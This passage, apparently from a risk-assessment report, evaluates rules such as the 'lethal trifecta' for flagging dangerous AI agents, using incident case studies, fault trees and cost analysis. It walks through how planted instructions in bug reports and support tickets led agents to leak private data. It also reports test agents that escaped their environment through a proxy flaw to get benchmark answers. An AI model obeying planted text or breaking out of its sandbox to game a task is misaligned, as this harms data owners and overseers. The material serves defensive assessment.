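If malware is rare, nearly all of Kirin's flags are false alarms. Even so, a flagged app is almost ten times as likely to be malware as an average app, because Kirin flags so few apps. Among the agents in the AI Risk Quadrant, the lethal trifecta flag can't raise the likelihood of a real risk by nearly as large a factor.

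The scoring methods did better. Peng and colleagues' simplest one estimates how unusual an app's list of permissions is. If a share θ of all apps request a permission, requesting it adds

ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ)

to the app's risk score, compared with not requesting it. Only 2.3% of the store's apps asked to read text messages, so that permission adds 3.7 points. A permission that 30% of apps request adds 0.8. The method would treat a permission that most apps request as a sign of safety, so the researchers suggest leaving out internet access, the only one above 50%.

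This score is a weighted sum, and therefore a compensatory rule. Its weights are based on how rare each permission is, so setting them requires no examples of malware. It worked because malware requested unusual permissions. For example, 60% of the malicious apps requested permission to read text messages.

Peng and colleagues measured each method by the chance that it would score a randomly chosen malicious app higher than a randomly chosen app from the store. Every version of their model exceeded 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirin gives only a yes or no, but if ties count as half, its flag rates of 39% for malicious apps and 4% for store apps correspond to 67.5%. This measure puts Kirin at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to rank apps. Still, Peng and colleagues found that all their models significantly outperformed Kirin at identifying malware.

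The version the researchers recommend also uses expert judgement, giving extra weight to 26 permissions they considered critical. Malware therefore can't lower its score much by dropping rare permissions it doesn't need. Removing any permission lowers the score, which gives honest developers a reason to request fewer. Under Kirin, a developer gains nothing from removing permissions until the app no longer matches any rule.

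False alarms are hard to define even with real malware to compare against. Peng and colleagues describe an app that showed pictures of Justin Bieber when a text message arrived. It requested 17 permissions, partly for its advertising networks, and one of them let it intercept outgoing calls. The researchers found no obviously malicious code, and the app never used that permission, but a later version could have used it without asking the user again. A strict auditor might therefore call the flag a real risk, even though it would be a false alarm in a count of malware.

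Permission rules count an unused permission against an Android app in the same way as a used one, a weakness that *DroidAPIMiner* also points out. An Android app can't use a permission that it hasn't requested, so developers tend to ask for too much. A skill's list of tools, by contrast, doesn't restrict what the skill can do, and authors more often leave things out. Rules based on declarations will therefore tend to raise false alarms for apps and miss risks in skills.

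The Android results are the best evidence that a score can outperform combination rules on real malicious software, but they apply only partly to the lethal trifecta. Malware can harm a phone's owner in many ways, and Kirin's nine rules covered only some of them. An app that sends expensive text messages doesn't need access to private data. The trifecta covers one type of data theft, which can't succeed unless all three conditions are present. An accurate check for those conditions should therefore miss few such thefts, even if most of the agents it flags never leak anything.

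## Which real incidents the rules would have caught

To estimate recall, an assessor needs real risks that somebody has already found, and published incidents are the obvious source. Seven documented cases from 2025 and 2026 give a first idea of recall. Two are demonstrations in which researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. The other five involved real attackers, real malicious files or real accidents. Willison published his rule three weeks after the first demonstration, and Meta's Agents Rule of Two came after both, so the verdicts on those two cases are retrospective. An assessor could have applied either rule before the other five, although a flag would not always have prevented the harm.

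### Agents that met all three conditions

Willison's GitHub connector example comes from a May 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, which discovered the attack and describes it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company created a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories, then filed a bug report on the game that contained hidden instructions. When the owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open bug reports, the model read the private repositories and published some of their contents in a proposed change to the game, including the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

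Both rules flag this agent, but the program that ran the model asks users to confirm each tool call by default, so a lenient assessor could decide that the agent complies with Meta's rule. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The danger came from what the agent could reach, so there was no bug in the connector's code to fix. GitHub (2025) later added a scan that looks for passwords and other credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. This closes one way for data to leak, but the scan isn't designed to catch other private information, such as a salary.

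Researchers at General Analysis demonstrated a similar theft with a connector for Supabase, a database service (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). A customer files a support ticket containing instructions for a coding agent. When a developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets, it copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the customer can read them. The tokens leak through a write to the company's own database rather than a request to an outside server, so an assessor could easily mistake the write for an internal action.

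Read-only mode would remove that channel, as Willison points out. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recommends removing the private data instead, by never connecting an agent to a live customer database. Supabase had already tried classifiers and warnings in query results, which lowered the risk but did not eliminate it. As of September 2025, no Supabase customer had reported a leak through the connector.

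OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and that can run commands on its owner's computer. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) explains its risks in terms of the lethal trifecta, and both rules flag it. But much of the documented trouble came from malicious skills that owners installed themselves, which gave attackers direct access. Koi Security's first audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. Blocking all web pages and all email from strangers would satisfy Willison's rule but wouldn't stop an owner from installing one of these skills. The rules therefore correctly flag OpenClaw, but partly for a reason that doesn't match how it was attacked.

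### Harm by changing state

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool for locked-out users. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it.

Accounts of the cause differ. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports the hackers' claim that they asked the chatbot to change the email address on a target's account. Krebs on Security (2026) likewise describes people tricking the bot. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general, in its *Incident Notification* (2026), that the tool had worked as intended. According to Meta, a bug in separate code meant that the system did not check whether the address a user supplied matched the one on the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. Both versions may be true,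 since a user whose unchecked address the bot passed to faulty code could think they had tricked the bot.

This tool probably passes Willison's rule. It took text from strangers and could send email, but the attackers didn't need it to read private data, because once they had a way to change the password, they could log in and read the account themselves. An assessor could argue that a reset link is private data, in which case the rule flags the tool. Meta's rule flags it more easily, because account recovery is a sensitive system and resetting a password changes state.

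Even so, Meta's rule might not have prevented the takeovers. It allows an agent to have all three properties if there is a reliable means of validation, and the email check was supposed to be one. An assessor who read only the design would have seen the check and removed the flag. To discover that the check didn't work, someone would have had to test it with the wrong email address.

### Harm without an attacker

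In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information, which saw an incident report, wrote that the agent posted a reply without approval and that the episode exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI news, adds that the agent's advice was inaccurate and that the incident lasted about two hours. Those details are less certain because the entry's summary is AI-generated.

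Both rules pass this agent, because its input came from a colleague and there is no sign that data left the company. It resembles agent Y in the earlier example, which both rules passed but the mean flagged. An assessor could make Meta's rule flag the forum agent by treating colleagues' posts as untrustworthy, but then most workplace agents would also count as handling untrustworthy input.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker either, and nobody is known to have planted instructions. According to Lee, OpenAI's models took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend to get a benchmark's answers, and escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that relays network traffic. An assessor who inspected the test environment beforehand would also have underestimated the agents' outbound access, because the agents gained more during the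 test. Both rules rely on an agent having only the access its owner gave it, which is a poor assumption for a model whose task is to break into systems.

### Conditions spread over several systems

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, it added a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports, which any GitHub user could file. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that this agent could run shell commands but, on GitHub, could only read the code and write on bug reports. The tokens for publishing Cline's software belonged to a different program, a nightly release job.

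The security researcher Adnan Khan found a path from the agent to the release job and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). The two programs shared a cache, which stores files for reuse. Instructions planted in a bug report could make the agent leave tampered files in the cache. The release job would load them that night and expose its tokens to the attacker.

Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, and Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the release roughly eight hours later. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. Khan presumes the attacker used the weakness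 he had reported, but this is unconfirmed.

The bug-report agent clearly met two of the three conditions, because it read strangers' text and could contact the internet. The only secret it could reach directly was the key to Anthropic's model. If that key counts as private data, both rules flag the agent, but many harmless agents also hold such a key. Hiding the key would then have cleared the flag while leaving the publishing tokens exposed. If the key doesn't count, both rules pass the agent unless the assessor knows about the cache.

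Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that checking components one at a time can miss this kind of danger. Suppose a company has two agents:

- The first reads customers' emails and confidential files. It can't send anything out, but it can save notes in a shared folder.
- The second turns notes from that folder into posts on the company's public website. It has no access to the emails or the files.

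The first agent has no outbound channel. The second appears to have neither private data nor untrusted input if the assessor trusts the shared folder. Each passes Willison's rule, yet an attacker can email the first agent instructions to copy a confidential file into its notes, and the second may then publish the file.

In Spera's notation, u₁ is the ability to collect private data on a stranger's instructions, u₂ is the ability to publish, and f is the forbidden result, a leak. One rule links them: u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything the set leads to once all the rules have been applied:

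cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent alone leads to f, but the pair does, because the rule joins its preconditions with "and". If every rule had only one precondition, one of the agents alone could reach anything the pair could, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, since security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that depended on several others jointly. These were ordinary dependencies between tools, and the data contain no safety incidents.

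The remedy is to pool the abilities of all the connected systems and check the pool for forbidden combinations. Spera proved that a group is unsafe exactly when its pool contains at least one minimal forbidden combination. Finding all the minimal combinations can be very hard in general, but Willison's rule has only one and Meta's has four, so the check is easy. Deciding what belongs in the pool is harder. At Cline, the pool had to include a release job that involved no language model, and Khan writes that people often misunderstand how GitHub's cache is shared. Pooling too widely flags systems that can't pass anything to each other. SkillReact pooled the abilities of every pair of skills and flagged more than a fifth of the pairs.

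The shared store can also carry data between one agent's sessions. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the GitHub demonstration. But if the agent saves notes about a private repository and reads them in a later session on a public repository, it can leak the data while staying within the limit.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, as before, U stands for untrusted input, P for private data, S for sensitive systems, O for an outbound channel and W for the ability to change state.

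| Case | Type | Conditions present | Willison's rule | Meta's rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | Demonstration | U, P, O, W | Flags | Flags | Invariant Labs |
| Supabase connector, mid-2025 | Demonstration | U, P, S, O, W | Flags | Flags | Willison; Supabase |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Malicious skills in its marketplace | U, P, S, O, W | Flags | Flags | Li and colleagues |
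| Cline's bug-report agent, February 2026 | Attack, route presumed | U, O, W; P and S doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Cline; Khan |
| Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | Accident | P or S (presumed), W | Passes | Passes | The Information; OECD |
| Instagram support tool, April–May 2026 | Attack | U, S, O, W; P doubtful | Doubtful | Flags | Meta; Maine Attorney General |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | No human attacker | W; O gained during the test | Passes | Passes | Lee |

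Excluding demonstrations, Willison's rule clearly flags one of the five cases, a recall of 20%. If a model key and a reset link count as private data, it flags three, a recall of 60%. Meta's rule flags two or three of the five. Neither rule was designed for harm without an attacker. Of the three cases that involved an attacker, Willison's rule flags between one and three, and Meta's flags two or three.

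In two cases, planted text clearly made a single agent leak private data, but both were demonstrations, as was EchoLeak. The rules would probably catch most thefts of this kind, since such a theft needs all the conditions they check. These cases give much less reason to expect that the rules would catch most agent incidents in general.

### Why published incidents are a biased test

Adding more cases from the same kind of record would not fix these figures. Willison's article on the trifecta lists 17 products and features that researchers had attacked in this way. His rule should flag all of them, but only because he chose them as examples of the pattern. Invariant Labs found the GitHub weakness with a scanner that it offers to customers and built to detect harmful sequences of tool use. Researchers are less likely to find, or recognise, a danger that nobody has described yet.

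Incident records also leave out the agents that met the same conditions and came to no harm. Neelou and colleagues found all three conditions in 98 of 100 agents. Flagging 98% of agents at random would provide no information, but it would have an 87% chance of flagging all seven cases in the table and would usually beat both rules on recall.

Conditions are also easier to see after an attack. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *The Lethal Trifecta*, a wiki page last edited by an AI agent, counts Cline as a trifecta case because the agent had access to the secrets used for building and releasing software. The agent's permissions didn't include those secrets, and an assessor in December 2025 would have needed to know about the cache to connect the agent to them. The definition can also change. Supabase quotes Willison's three conditions correctly, then restates them in "technical terms" as a language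 model, autonomous tool calls and access to private data, a version that omits untrusted input and would flag Meta's internal agent. A fairer back-test would give assessors only documents written before each incident, mixed with documents for agents that had no incident, without revealing which agents had incidents.

Larger incident collections provide more cases but can keep the same bias. The AI Incident Database lists the Cline compromise as an incident with five reports, but it also holds a copy of Invariant Labs' post about a demonstration, so anyone counting attacks has to separate real attacks from demonstrations. The OECD monitor draws on news coverage, which favours well-known companies.

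Databases of software flaws are more systematic, but they are organised around defects in particular products, so a dangerous combination of working tools, like the one in the GitHub demonstration, may never get an entry. The OpenClaw flaws that Li and colleagues single out are a hijacked browser connection and a way to gain extra privileges, both familiar kinds of software bug. Lee reports that the US National Vulnerability Database has scored only 15–20% of new flaws since April 2026, so a back-test that relied on its severity scores would miss most of the recent ones.

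A better test would record which conditions each agent or skill in a list meets, then follow all of them to see which ones attackers exploit. The 100 agents that Neelou and colleagues rated would make a poor starting point, because all but two met every condition. The 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues scanned would work better, because 628 met all three conditions and 5,681 did not. Suppose that over the next year attackers exploited 1% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, or about six skills in each. The flagged skills would be ten times as likely to be exploited, but the rule would catch only a little over half of the exploited skills.

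## When the combination should decide

Until someone follows a large group of agents in this way, an assessor has to reason from how the attack works and what it would cost to prevent. Engineers analyse such problems with fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### The attack as an AND gate

Suppose the unwanted event is that an attacker obtains private data through an agent. Four things have to happen:

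- A: the attacker's text reaches the model
- B: the model obeys it
- C: the agent can reach private data
- D: the data leaves through a channel the attacker can read

In a fault tree, these events meet at an AND gate, which produces the unwanted event only if all of them occur. The chance of theft is the product of the chances of each step, given the earlier ones:

P(theft) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

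A, C and D correspond to the three conditions, and B depends on how well the model resists. If we invent yearly values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 for A to D, they multiply to a 2% chance of theft. Using a model that obeys half as often lowers the chance to 1%, and closing every outbound channel lowers it to zero. Encrypting stored files leaves it at 2%, because the agent decrypts the files it reads.

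The phrase "given the earlier ones" matters because attackers choose their targets. If one in ten of a company's agents can read payroll records, an assessor might put P(C) at 0.1. But attackers who want payroll records will aim at those agents, so the right figure could be close to 1.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a cut set as a combination of basic events that can cause the unwanted event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event makes it insufficient. A, B, C and D form a minimal cut set. An agent that can leak through both email and images has two minimal cut sets, one for each channel, and blocking email breaks only one. To prevent the leak, the developer has to block both channels, remove the private data or keep out strangers' text. Superhuman AI's makers had closed the obvious channel but missed another, so a complete cut set remained.

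One way NASA measures an event's importance is by how far the risk would fall if that event could not happen. When there is only one cut set, every event in it is equally important by this measure, so the developer can remove whichever is cheapest.

A fault tree covers only the event at its top. The tree for data theft leaves out deleted files and fraudulent refunds, which each need their own tree.

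### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that an attacker exploits the agent in a given year, and L the loss if that happens. The expected loss is p × L. A restriction that removes a share r of the risk leaves p × (1 − r) × L, so it saves p × L × r. If the restriction costs C a year, including the work the agent can no longer do, it pays for itself when

p × L × r > C

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) uses the same product to judge US spending against terrorism. The factor r is easy to forget. *Security ROI* (Schneier on Security, 2008) gives the example of a shop with a 10% yearly chance of a $10,000 robbery. Protection is worth $1,000 a year only if it prevents every robbery, so a lock that halves the chance is worth at most $500 a year.

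A court case illustrates r. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury. He found that an attendant on board would not have kept the barge from breaking loose, but could have called for help before it sank. He therefore reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision. In effect, r was 0 for the collision and close to 1 for the sinking.

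The next table applies the rule to two agents that both meet all three conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Room-booking assistant | Payroll assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of exploitation, p | 2% | 2% |
| Loss, L | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Share of risk removed, r | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yearly saving, p × L × r | $360 | $180,000 |
| Yearly cost of restriction, C | $5,000 | $60,000 |
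| Restrict? | No | Yes |
| Break-even p | 28% | 0.67% |

The two agents have the same combination of capabilities and the same chance of being exploited, but only one is worth the cost of restricting. A rule that restricts every agent with the lethal trifecta would waste money on the room-booking assistant.

The last row is C ÷ (L × r), the chance of exploitation at which the restriction just pays for itself. An assessor who doesn't know whether p is 1% or 5% can still justify restricting the payroll assistant, because both figures are above 0.67%. Mueller and Stewart used the same method on $75 billion of extra yearly security spending, which they assumed had removed 45% of the risk. The spending would pay for itself only if, without it, terrorists would carry out at least 1,667 successful attacks a year costing $100 million each.

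They also criticise the US Department of Homeland Security for adding likelihood to loss. The department often rated a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack out of 80, rated the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two scores. A target that scores 80 and 0 would rank above one that scores 50 and 20, although nobody will attack the first. Multiplying the scores would give the first target a zero. An agent score that adds likelihood to impact has the same flaw.

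### When the attacker chooses the target

The break-even rule treats p as a fixed property of the agent, like the chance of a flood. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that an attacker chooses using information the defender may not have. In their example, attack plan B has a 60% chance of success and plan A has 30%. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't, splitting the defences between the two plans saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 if the defender spends everything on stopping B.

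Attackers can study agents by practising on their own copy of a product. Suppose a company has five agents that can all read the same customer database, and an attack would succeed against four of them 1% of the time and against the fifth 20% of the time. The average is 4.8%, but an attacker who finds the weakest agent succeeds 20% of the time. Improving the other four would not lower that rate. If the company can't tell which agent is weakest, it may do better to restrict access to the database for all five.

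When p is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the probabilities the defender can't rule out. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The payroll assistant's expected loss could reach $500,000 without a restriction, compared with $110,000 with one ($50,000 of remaining risk plus the restriction's $60,000 cost), so the company should restrict it. For the room-booking assistant, the worst case is $1,000 without the restriction and $5,100 with it, so the company should leave it unrestricted.

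Even the room-booking assistant needs restricting once the top of the range for p passes 28%. If the assessor won't rule out any value of p, the worst case is $20,000 without the restriction and $7,000 with it. Caution can therefore justify a blanket rule, but only for someone who considers near-certain exploitation a serious possibility. Mueller and Stewart would call that probability neglect, because it treats the worst outcome as if it were bound to happen. A sensible compromise is to take the top of the range from tests in which attackers get many attempts at the agent's own model.

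### Five tests for an override

If p × L × r can settle each case, an override may seem unnecessary. The trouble is that someone has to estimate p for every agent, often the team that wants to launch it, and a small change to a guess can reverse the result. An override amounts to doing the calculation once for a whole class of agents, so that nobody can reopen it each time. That is reasonable when the combination passes five tests:

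1. The conditions complete a causal chain that ends in the harm.
2. No other factor in the score breaks that chain.
3. The loss is grave, or nobody can undo it.
4. An assessor can check whether the conditions hold.
5. The developer can afford to remove at least one of them.

The lethal trifecta passes the first test if the model might obey planted text. A shorter list can also pass if the missing condition is assumed to hold. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies, warns about combining sensitive data with external sending and doesn't mention untrusted input. The omission is consistent because OpenAI also tells companies to assume that everything an agent reads is untrusted.

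The second test shows when an average is dangerous. Good logging doesn't break the chain, so it should earn no credit against data theft. A resistant model weakens the chain without breaking it. A control outside the model can come closer to breaking it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models with a separate program that checked each tool call against what the user's task allowed. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the program let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. A warning in the prompt was much less dependable, cutting one model's obedience to the attacker from 86% to 55% but the other's only from 67% to 65%. Frontier models obey far less often than these two, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. If such a control does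 block the leak, the assessor should record the condition as absent instead of taking a few points off a score.

Data theft often passes the third test because, as OpenAI notes, a company can't always undo a disclosure. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a competitor that has seen its price list will still know the prices. The room-booking assistant fails this test because a stranger gains very little by learning when a meeting room is free.

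The trifecta passes the fourth test more easily than a combination that includes long-range autonomy, because an assessor can check for the trifecta by listing the agent's tools and trying to send data out. If a check is inconclusive, the assessor should treat the condition as present.

If a combination fails the fifth test, the override amounts to refusing the agent, and C becomes the agent's full value. Refusal can still be right if the possible loss is large enough, but the assessor should make that decision openly, taking C into account.

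### What it costs to remove a condition

Developers can remove any of the three conditions. To keep out untrusted input, Meta suggests that an internal coding agent could filter everything it reads by author, with staff reviewing anything blocked by mistake. To remove private data, some developers offer what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Codex cloud, the OpenAI coding agent that runs on the company's servers, is the clearest example of removing the outbound channel.

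OpenAI launched Codex cloud with no network access while the agent worked. Users replied that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. For instance, an agent without a connection could not install a software package that it might need but its user had forgotten to include. OpenAI added optional access on 3 June 2025. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the feature was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs".

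Internet access is still off by default, and users enable it project by project. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent takes over. This is a clever way to make the restriction less disruptive, because most packages can be installed before the model reads anything a stranger wrote. Codex's history shows that users asked for internet access, but not how much work they lost without it.

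Users who enable access can limit it to an allowlist of permitted sites. In an example from OpenAI, a bug report contains instructions for Codex to run a script that sends the latest change to a private project to an outside server. The preset allowlist for common software packages would block that script because the server isn't on it. But the list includes GitHub and other sites where anyone can publish. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that attackers can still get data out through the preset list, by routes that researchers have demonstrated. Superhuman AI's allowlist failed in much the same way. Users can also block requests that upload data, but the address of an ordinary page request can carry data too.

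The quality of a check matters as much as its presence. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 working attacks against four versions of their checking program. A plain list of permitted tools let through 27. Simple checks on the details of each call, such as the recipient, let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. The version that tied each call to the user's task let through one. An assessor could write "allowlist present" for any of the four versions.

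Splitting the agent in two protects against more kinds of attack but restricts what it can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design in which one model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but can't call tools, and only returns values such as a date or an invoice number. CaMeL builds on this design by tracking where each value came from and blocking forbidden uses. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

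Some users may lose more tasks than that average suggests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. One such task is "Do what my manager asks in this email." A company whose agents mostly do such work would lose far more than one task in twelve.

Human approval leaves all three conditions in place and relies on a person to stop the leak. Its value depends on what the person approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that if a user approves one use of the email tool, a planted instruction can use up that approval before the intended email is sent. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can go out. But the user still has to read it, and Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command only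 13.6% of the time.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated approval by a much more careful reviewer, who catches 90% of bad requests when fresh and fewer when tired. Even so, when approval was the only defence, a fully hijacked model that kept sending requests got a severe action approved in every simulated attack. They suggest an approval budget, under which the software refuses further requests after a set number. Approval worked better behind the checking program. Reviewing actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10, but required roughly one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

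We can use the break-even rule to compare these controls. If human approval stopped 13.6% of thefts from the payroll assistant, it would save $27,200 a year. But it would cost about $36,700 a year if 50 employees each spent five minutes a day on approvals, for 220 days a year at $40 an hour. An allowlist that removed 90% of the risk would save $180,000 a year, so the company could put a lot of work into getting the list right and still save money.

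### A two-stage procedure

An assessor can apply the rule first and the score second:

1. If an agent may have the combination and the possible loss is above a set limit, it must have a control that breaks the chain. The control has to work outside the model, and someone has to test it. No score can waive this requirement.
2. A score then ranks the flagged agents, so that the company fixes the most dangerous ones first. It also ranks the agents that the rule did not flag, for other kinds of harm.

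The break-even rule can set the limit in the first stage. A restriction pays for itself when L is greater than C ÷ (p × r). With a C of $60,000, a p of 2% and an r of 0.9, the limit is about $3.3 million. A cautious company that uses a p of 5% would set it at $1.3 million.

Of the three example agents, X, the careful firm's mail assistant, has the lowest mean score but would need a control if its mail is sensitive enough. Y passes the first stage because it reads only text written by employees, but its mean score of 6.5 would send it to a reviewer who looks for mistakes and excessive access.

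Using the flag and the score together works even when the flag applies to 98 agents out of 100, because the flag only has to require a control and the score sets the order in which agents get it. Agents should be ranked by likelihood multiplied by loss. Where likelihood is mostly guesswork, it is safer to follow OpenAI's advice and rank by potential impact. Errors in the score do less damage than in a scheme based on scores alone, because they change when an agent gets its control but not whether it gets one.

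The main weakness is the queue, because an agent that waits six months for a control is exposed all that time, and attackers have no reason to follow the company's order. Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who sees a ranking of five attacks and picks the middle one, because the defender has prepared for the most likely attack and the least likely one may not work. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its ranking private, setting a deadline for every flagged agent, and closing the outbound channels of the most dangerous agents until their controls are ready.

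### Gaming and partly met conditions

If a rule applies only when three conditions are met, teams have a reason to make one of them appear unmet. A team can score its private data as 4 instead of 5, or divide one agent into two that share a folder. Some controls also rely on labels that a tool's author supplies. OpenAI's Codex documentation guarantees an approval request for a destructive action if the tool labels that action as destructive, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the author leaves out the label.

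Assessors can make gaming harder by testing what an agent does. For example, they can put a harmless marked phrase among the private data, plant an instruction to send it out, and check whether it gets out. The result goes out of date when the agent changes. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, and advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them.

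Staff can also get around a rule by using another tool instead of the approved agent. OpenAI notes controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. If a fifth of the payroll assistant's use moved to personal accounts with the same risk, r would fall from 0.9 to 0.72 and the yearly saving from $180,000 to $144,000. The restriction would still be worth its cost, but one with a smaller net saving might not be.

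Default settings can undo a rule as well. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* describes a firewall that limits which sites its coding agent can contact. By default, each repository in an organisation decides whether to keep the firewall on. People who turn it off for their own convenience may expose the whole organisation to loss.

How to treat a partly met condition depends on which part is missing. Codex with the preset allowlist has a narrower outbound channel than Codex with full access, but an attacker needs only one permitted site where the agent can send data and the attacker can read it. If such a site exists, the assessor should count the channel as present, however short the allowlist is.

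Less sensitive data reduces the loss from a theft but doesn't make the theft any harder. The original combination rule didn't apply to Agent Z because its order records scored only 4 for private data. But an attacker can steal order records as easily as payroll records, so Z meets the private-data condition, and the 4 should be reflected in L, the loss. Suppose a leak would cost $500,000, p is 5% because almost nobody supervises Z, and an allowlist would remove 90% of the risk. The allowlist would save $22,500 a year, so Z should have one if it costs less than that.
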